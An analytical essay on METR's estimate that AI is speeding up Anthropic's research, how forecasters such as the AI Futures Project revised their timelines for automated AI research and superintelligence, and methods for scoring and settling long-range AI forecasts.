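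The benchmark scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by 10 points a year, a 1.9x speedup would mean a rise of 19 points in the following year, or nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate.

Much of the evidence for this comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae, Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the argument that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. He says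 one could still argue this from the public models alone.

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap between Anthropic's 1.9x acceleration and the 1.4x for all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the trend across all developers less reliable than Anthropic's.

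A low starting rate would also inflate the 1.9x estimate. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 25% higher, the estimate falls to about 1.5x. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. METR's estimate could instead be too low if further automation of research is about to speed up progress more.

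METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions.

In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them with little effort and individual speed differs from company-wide speed. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall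 risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted material. The redacted material included the reasons for the 80% guess and the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding had changed several times during the work and it wasn't confident.

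### From 2x to 1.7x

The AI Futures Project needed a different quantity from METR's headline figure. Its model predicts AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI's own contribution speeds up overall AI progress. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings imply 1.7x. If *A* is the total acceleration and *f* is the share of it due to AI, a simple way to calculate this is

1 + f × (A − 1).

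With METR's 1.9x and 80%, that gives 1.72x. Starting from 2x gives 1.8x. One can also apply the share to the logarithm of the acceleration, and 2^0.8 is about 1.74, so the method hardly matters. The inputs matter much more:

| Total acceleration | Share due to AI | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end of METR's range) | 80% | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 80% | 1.32x |
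| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.72x |
| 3x (high end of METR's range) | 80% | 2.6x |

METR's 80% was a guess about Anthropic, so the second row is only an illustration. The first row is the most interesting because Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would have been little surprise.

The figure 1.7x has three different meanings in this debate. In the Haiku 5.5 documentation, it is the growth in benchmark scores, whatever caused it. In Greenblatt's private estimate, which the AI Futures Project used in August, it is how much AI speeds up research labour. The third meaning is a speed-up of all AI progress, which is a much larger effect than the same speed-up of research labour.

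Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to make up the whole difference. Suppose software normally provides a fraction *a* of progress. To double the overall pace, software must then improve

1 + 1/a

times as fast as before. That is 3 times if software provides half of progress and 2.5 times if it provides two-thirds. Cotra arrives at about 2.5x to 3x, and uses 2x to 3x to allow for doubts about METR's estimate.

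Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in research, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by compute. Labour must then speed up by the square of the speedup in software progress, or 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She tentatively concludes that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

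Cotra notes that this is close to the 12x from the staff polls. It is far from what forecasters believed in August, when Kokotajlo's inputs implied a coding uplift of only about 2.5x by November. AI may have been helping researchers far more than he thought, or METR's estimate may be too high. The square may also be wrong, since it assumes that labour has an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.8, the required uplift would be only 2.4x to 3.9x before allowing for harder discoveries. Nobody has measured that exponent well, so the agreement with the polls isn't strong confirmation of either number.

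### Filtering the simulated futures

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would cause an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November 2026. The group had published those forecasts less than three months earlier.

Lifland and colleagues first responded by leaving the model unchanged and filtering its output. The model had already simulated many possible futures, each with different inputs. They kept only the futures in which the acceleration matched METR's estimate and looked at when SAR arrived in them. This applies Bayes' rule, treating each future as either fitting the evidence or not.

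An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AI improves research quickly in 10% of the simulated futures and slowly in the other 90%, and that 30% of the fast futures but only 1% of the slow ones reach 1.7x by November. Then 3.9% of all the futures pass the filter, and 77% of those are fast. If SAR arrives by the end of 2027 in 80% of fast futures and 10% of slow ones, filtering raises the probability of SAR by then from 17% to 64%.

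In the real model, filtering on 1.7x gave a median date for SAR of February 2027, only three months after the forecast. In the remaining futures, AI tended to have good research taste already. In the median case, its taste matched a typical human researcher's by September 2026.

The group then added a second condition, that the acceleration had been 1.2x in May 2026, and the dates moved later. In the futures that met the first condition, the acceleration had typically grown even faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, so the second condition removed many of the most extreme futures.

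A strict filter treats 1.7x as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3x. A better method would weight each simulated future by how likely METR would be to issue its report in that future. In the invented example, suppose METR would have a 60% chance of issuing such a report if the acceleration had reached 1.7x and a 5% chance if it hadn't. The chance that the acceleration has reached 1.7x is then only 33%, because so few of the simulated futures reached it. The probability of SAR by the end of 2027 rises from 17% to 31%, rather than to the 64% given by the strict filter.

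How far to move therefore depends mainly on that 5%. The figure should be low because METR had unusually good access and reported a result that its own team hadn't expected, but the team's disagreements over how to read the data are a reason to raise it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team was divided and uncertain on some points but still believed that the rate of improvement had doubled.

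### The simpler extrapolations

The AI Futures Project also tried several methods that don't need the full model. One uses Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

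| Method | Date for SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, though growth could also be faster than exponential |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Leaves out the speed-up that automation causes |
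| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much automation there was a year earlier |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 (median) | Treats an uncertain estimate as exact |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but the six aren't independent. Most use data from Anthropic, several rely on what its staff say about their own productivity, and the forecasters had read METR's report before choosing the methods.

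Whether the automation level is projected to rise from 26% to 100% by late 2027 depends on which curve one fits to a few data points, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. Anthropic says that Claude hasn't reached full autonomy in any area it measured, and an SAR would have to work without human researchers in all of them.

Taking everything together, the forecasters judged SAR likely in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both estimates assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published the update five days after METR's report because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

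Lifland's change was the largest. His August percentiles for an Automated Coder imply that he then thought SAR before 2028 was quite unlikely. If his probability was, for illustration, 15%, moving past 50% would require evidence at least 5.7 times as likely if SAR arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't. A report that overturned his estimate of how much AI was already contributing could be that strong, if he trusts it.

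### Whether a surprise should change the forecast or the model

A model that gave less than 4% to something and then apparently saw it happen may simply have been unlucky. But forecasters should also trust it less. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model, which gave the evidence a 4% chance, and 20% confident that some other account of AI research was right, which gave it a 25% chance. Their confidence in the model should fall to

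0.80 × 0.04 / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 39%.

This is a problem for the filtering method, because filtering can only select from futures the model can produce. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few futures that reached 1.7x may have done so for the wrong reasons, which would make their course after November 2026 a poor guide to reality.

The group knew this and looked for the cause of the failure by testing different inputs and changes to the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues call that analysis highly preliminary and say they could not reach strong conclusions. They still changed their forecasts, which is reasonable because a forecaster who finds that a model has underestimated current progress has no reason to keep its earlier dates. The simpler extrapolations also point to early dates without relying on the part of the model that failed, although they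 use the same data.

Doubt about the model should mostly widen the forecast. One explanation of the surprise is that AI's research taste is already good, in which case SAR is probably close. Another is that AI is extremely useful for coding and running experiments but still poor at deciding what to work on. In that case, progress could be fast now but slow down once those gains are used up, and SAR could arrive years later. The filtered model supports the first explanation, since AI matches the median researcher's taste in its typical surviving future. METR heard at Anthropic that AI mainly assists people, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

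The filtered forecast has the advantage that people can check it soon. If there is no SAR by March 2027, about half of the futures that passed the filter will have been wrong.

### Reactions in November 2026

Forecasters who read the same report disagreed about how much new information it contained. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

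She also compared the findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, which define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

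Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been saying that AI was speeding up their research, and about six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. He thought that anyone making a major update was probably right to make it, but must have been mistaken before. Even so, he put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the estimates of the forecasters he had not expected to be surprised.

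His criticism is partly fair. The AI Futures Project had discounted what company researchers were saying, and those researchers now look closer to the truth than its model does. But the Opus 5.5 figure came out after the August forecasts, so the group couldn't have used it. A company's statement about its own speed is also weaker evidence than an outside organisation's agreement with it, so someone who had doubted the companies was right to revise their estimate when METR agreed with them.

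The most obvious criticism was of the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

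McCandlish's reasons may be good, but outsiders still can't check the hidden evidence, so anyone who relies on the 80% figure is relying on METR's judgement. METR's record gives some reason to trust that judgement. In May, despite having free access to Anthropic's models, METR said publicly that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR has publicly ruled out only one rival explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training compute. Economists who attribute the acceleration to spending and other inputs could still point to more staff or more computing power for experiments, and the data needed to answer them is confidential. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a reputation for rapid progress helps a company do that, though this report could equally have encouraged regulators to act.

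A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, also appeared in November. Forecasters should treat it as unverified until mathematicians have checked it. For example, a forecaster might raise their probability of SAR by the end of 2027 from 30% to 56% if AI had found a valid proof, but keep it at 30% if the proof failed. While they think the proof has a 20% chance of being valid, their estimate should be about 35%. Even a correct proof would be only weak evidence that AI can choose good research directions.

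## Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast of ASI by 2030 until ASI arrives or the deadline passes. Until then, people can check the forecasters' record on resolved questions and whether their probabilities are consistent with each other. They can also agree in advance on how to decide whether ASI has arrived, since people who disagree about the forecast may well disagree about that too.

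### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring this takes many forecasts, and even well-calibrated forecasts may not be very useful. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible events happen. Someone who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events are more likely. Someone who gives 50% to twenty of them, ten of which happen, and 0% to the other eighty is just as well calibrated and much more useful.

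The Brier score measures both qualities at once. If *f* is the forecast, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(f − x)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In the example, the forecaster who says 10% every time averages 0.09, and the more discriminating one averages 0.05.

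The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 80% scores 1.61 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.36. The two rules differ most on extreme mistakes, because the Brier score can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite for anyone who gave 0% to something that happened. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used both rules and counted every forecast of 0% as 1% to avoid infinite scores.

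Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a Brier score of 0.16 if they report 20%, 0.20 if they report 0%, and 0.25 if they report 50%.

### How little one outcome proves

Suppose one forecaster gives ASI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%.

| Outcome | Brier score for 10% | Brier score for 50% | Log score for 10% | Log score for 50% | Likelihood ratio |
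|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI does not arrive | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.8 to 1 for the 10% forecaster |
| ASI arrives | 0.81 | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 5 to 1 for the 50% forecaster |

The first forecaster gave a 90% chance that 2030 would end without ASI, and the second gave 50%. If ASI has not arrived by then, the outcome favours the first by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to 1, although the second's Brier score will be 25 times as bad. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then think there is a 64% chance that the first had the better estimate. If ASI does arrive, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 to 1 in favour of the second, whose chance of having had the better estimate rises to 83%. Logarithmic scores reflect this ratio directly, because the difference between them is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

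If 10% were the right figure for each of many independent questions of this kind, it would take about eight of them, on average, for the evidence to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. But the 2030 question resolves only once, so any longer record has to come from other questions.

### Track records on nearer questions

The Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI progress were mostly too slow. In 2022, its participants forecast scores on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

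| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all four results. The true likelihood ratio in favour of the experts is therefore much smaller than the figure of about 65 to 1 that would come from multiplying the ratios for four independent yes-or-no questions. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, and neither group's members beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

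LEAP's panelists made similar mistakes later, when the pace of progress was easier to see. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment under that article explains that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen. The best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total solved by any AI. The forecast was still much too low, but the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

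In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. LEAP's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports as 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's own page lists about 4 hours, which would already be above all three medians. The groups disagreed more about when the horizon would reach 8 hours, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Reaching 8 hours would take little more than one further doubling, so it should soon be clear which group was closest.

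Some forecasts overestimated AI progress. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of whom already followed AI closely, to forecast 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus were far too optimistic about FrontierMath. Early in 2025, their median forecast in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, and the actual score fell well below the range they gave a 50% chance of containing it.

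| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Metaculus users | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
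| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey | Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |

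The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents were bad at forecasting, especially since two of the three medians were above 50%.

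In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, compares groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He estimates that developments the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

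Todd says he too underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which was more optimistic than most of LEAP. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with his forecast, because a June update corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), but the corrections can hardly explain such a large gap. Todd says he went wrong partly because he placed his forecasts about halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and the fast trend continued. He says he also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

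### Forecasters who grade themselves

Like Todd, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with what had happened and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the group put it at 70–90%.

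The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI would reach a $500 billion valuation about four months earlier than it did. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

Dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace gives new dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90%, it would happen between March 2027 and spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, so they didn't treat these dates as a forecast. With the slower growth included, their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

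Forecasters who grade their own predictions also choose the grading method, which can change the result. Averaging across categories of prediction gives 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. For METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the group's original model but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it had published, which contained an error. On AI's contribution to software research, the scenario looks too fast mainly because the forecasters later lowered their estimate of how useful AI had been in early 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering average and published their spreadsheet, so there is no sign that they were trying to look good, but an outsider might have made different choices.

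The yearly *State of AI Report* also grades its own predictions. Its *Predictions* (2026) page lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if partial hits count as misses. We can't tell whether this is good without a probability for each prediction. A forecaster who had given every prediction a 48% chance would be perfectly calibrated, while one who had given each a 90% chance would be severely overconfident.

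The Forecasting Research Institute's grading is more independent, because the institute scored other people's forecasts and chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity, so their low forecasts for AI did not come from general pessimism about technology.

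### From benchmarks to superintelligence

There is little evidence for giving the most weight on ASI to the forecasters who best predicted benchmark results. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. In the Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

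A forecast of ASI depends both on how fast benchmark scores will rise and on what high scores mean. Suppose two people both expect a FrontierMath score of 40%. One thinks such scores lead quickly to automated research and gives ASI by 2030 a 50% chance. The other thinks real research is a different kind of problem and gives it 5%. A score of 40.7% would make their benchmark forecasts equally accurate without resolving their disagreement about ASI. Epoch AI gives a real example. Eli Lifland expects ASI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close ASI is.

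Results outside benchmarks have been mixed. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This counts against anyone who predicted rapid economic change by 2026, but it does little to show which forecasters are right about ASI. *AI 2027*, for example, describes a world where most of the change happens first inside AI companies. Revenue, however, has grown faster than even the optimists in the AI Digest survey expected. Customers must be finding AI useful, though a product can earn a great deal without being close to superintelligence.

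Todd found that developments company leaders predicted within six months took up to 18, so their timelines could be too short by a factor of three. For a benchmark score, that is a delay of a year. If the same factor applied to a prediction of ASI within three years, ASI could take nine, which would move the forecast from 2029 to 2035.

The long record of forecasts that underestimated AI progress gives people who still rely on the same reasoning a good reason to shorten their timelines. Someone who gave low odds to the Olympiad gold because they thought language models couldn't reason should check whether their low estimate for ASI rests on the same belief. But no general rule converts an error on benchmarks into an error on ASI, and a forecaster who has already accounted for the fast trend shouldn't adjust for it again.

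### Long-range forecasts

Almost no one has tested whether people can forecast more than a few years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which countries' borders would change. By 2022 they could score all the answers.

The nuclear specialists did well, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else. They also beat a formula that was given in advance how often countries would go nuclear but not which ones. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone's accuracy fell as the deadline got further away, and it fell two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

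So expertise can help over decades, but in this study it helped in only one of two subjects, and nobody knew beforehand which it would be. The study was also small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was calm. By contrast, ASI would be the first event of its kind, and many of the people who expect it think it will come quickly.

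Their question about nuclear war is a closer parallel, because it also concerned an event with no recent precedent and enormous consequences. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years and 11% within 25. The others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists have the better (lower) logarithmic score, 0.09 against 0.21. If one had happened in the first ten years, they would have had the worse score, 3.21 against 2.63. Their good record on this question depends entirely on there having been no attack in those 25 years. A low forecast for ASI will likewise look better each year that ASI doesn't arrive, and very bad if it does. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss something that then happens.

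Long-range forecasts can be shown to be inconsistent long before anyone knows the outcome. If risk is constant, a 10% probability over five years implies 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people in the study who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for later dates by less than a constant risk would imply. An ASI forecaster might have a good reason to do the same, such as expecting investment to fall sharply after 2030, but they should be able to state that reason.

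Some inconsistencies can't be explained this way. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because every year before 2070 is also before 2100. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Two extra years can't account for that difference. The superforecasters were among the most accurate forecasters in the world on ordinary questions, but they probably put much less thought into their AGI forecasts than their reputation suggests.

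### Settling a disputed event

Even in 2031, people may not agree on whether ASI arrived in time. Forecasters have tried four ways of settling such questions.

Written criteria are the most common way to judge a forecast. They work well when the event is easy to observe, but the thing they refer to can change or vanish before the deadline. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question was never answered. The evidence may also be secret. Open Philanthropy found this to be a common obstacle to checking old long-range forecasts, along with vague wording and statistics that nobody collects any more. If a company keeps its best model to itself, a question about ASI could be unanswerable for years.

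People can also agree that an event happened but disagree about whether it meets a forecast's criteria. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Nobody has defined how much help counts as substantial. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. If the solution is correct, both groups expected this much too late, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

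A named judge can deal with cases that the criteria didn't foresee. The Persuasion Tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This is a clear question, but it is partly about Bostrom. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, thinks Bostrom would say so in time with 60% probability if it existed, and sees a 1% chance of his saying so if it didn't. Their answer should be

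0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 ≈ 7%.

The judge might also die, lose interest, or start using the word differently. If people bet large sums on the answer, someone could pressure him.

LEAP will settle its AGI question by a majority vote of its panelists. A group is harder to bribe than one person, and illness is less likely to prevent it from deciding. But a change in the panel's membership could change the result even if AI hasn't advanced. For example, 48% might vote yes in December 2030 and 52% a month later because a few sceptics have left. Panelists may also vote by their own idea of AGI instead of the written definition, and those who have publicly predicted a late date have a reason to keep voting no.

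Reciprocal scoring can be used before the outcome is known. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, the best way to match its answer is to do the same. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this by randomly assigning people to different scoring rules on questions whose outcomes could be checked. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a group that had no reward for accuracy.

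The same paper describes several weaknesses of the method. If everyone gave an obvious answer such as zero, they could all score perfectly with little effort. Organisers can discourage this by including people who are known to take the work seriously, since the others then have to match a careful answer. Forecasters also have a reason to copy the other team's bias if they think it has one, and to leave out private information that the other team won't have. Karger and colleagues reply that in a team of 50 people, if each has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That reasoning works for an obscure newspaper article but not for an unreleased model that only a company's own staff have seen, and the most valuable evidence about ASI may be of that kind.

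The Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. A superforecaster who privately gave AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, but expected the others to say 20%, would have scored best by answering about 20%. This incentive may partly explain why the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42% during the tournament. Reciprocal scoring can measure agreement between careful forecasters, but they would still get the highest score if they all agreed on a wrong answer.

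### Bets and markets

A bet makes people pay for their mistakes, which usually discourages exaggeration. For ASI, though, what people will stake also depends on how useful they expect money to be afterwards. Let *w* be the value of an extra dollar if ASI arrives, compared with its value if it doesn't. For someone who gives ASI a probability *p*, the highest price *q* worth paying for a contract that pays $1 if it arrives satisfies

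q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p),

ignoring interest. If *w* is 1, the price equals the probability. If the buyer puts *w* at 0.1, a 40% belief justifies a price of only about 6 cents. A price of 6 cents could therefore come from people who think ASI has a 6% chance and expect life to go on as usual, or from people who think it has a 40% chance and expect the end of the economy. The price alone can't distinguish them.

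People sometimes try to avoid this by having the sceptic pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the believer $100 now, and the believer must repay $200 in January 2031 if ASI hasn't arrived. The believer can spend the money while it is still useful and, ignoring interest, breaks even at a 50% chance of ASI. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to have the $200 ready, and someone who expects the world to change completely within four years has little reason to save. If the believer offers property as security, the bet becomes safer, but the believer loses much of the benefit of having the money early. Few people would do this for sums large enough to reveal much about their beliefs.

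Bets on intermediate milestones avoid part of the problem. A Superhuman AI Researcher, for example, might arrive in 2027 without making money worthless. Suppose one person gives it a 60% chance by the end of that year and another gives it 10%. If it arrives, the evidence favours the first person's forecast by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second's by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. The result would be at least as informative as the 2030 deadline was in the earlier example, and would come three years sooner. But the closer a milestone is to ASI, the less time the winner may have to use the money, perhaps only months. Milestones further from ASI, such as revenue, avoid this problem but provide less evidence about ASI.

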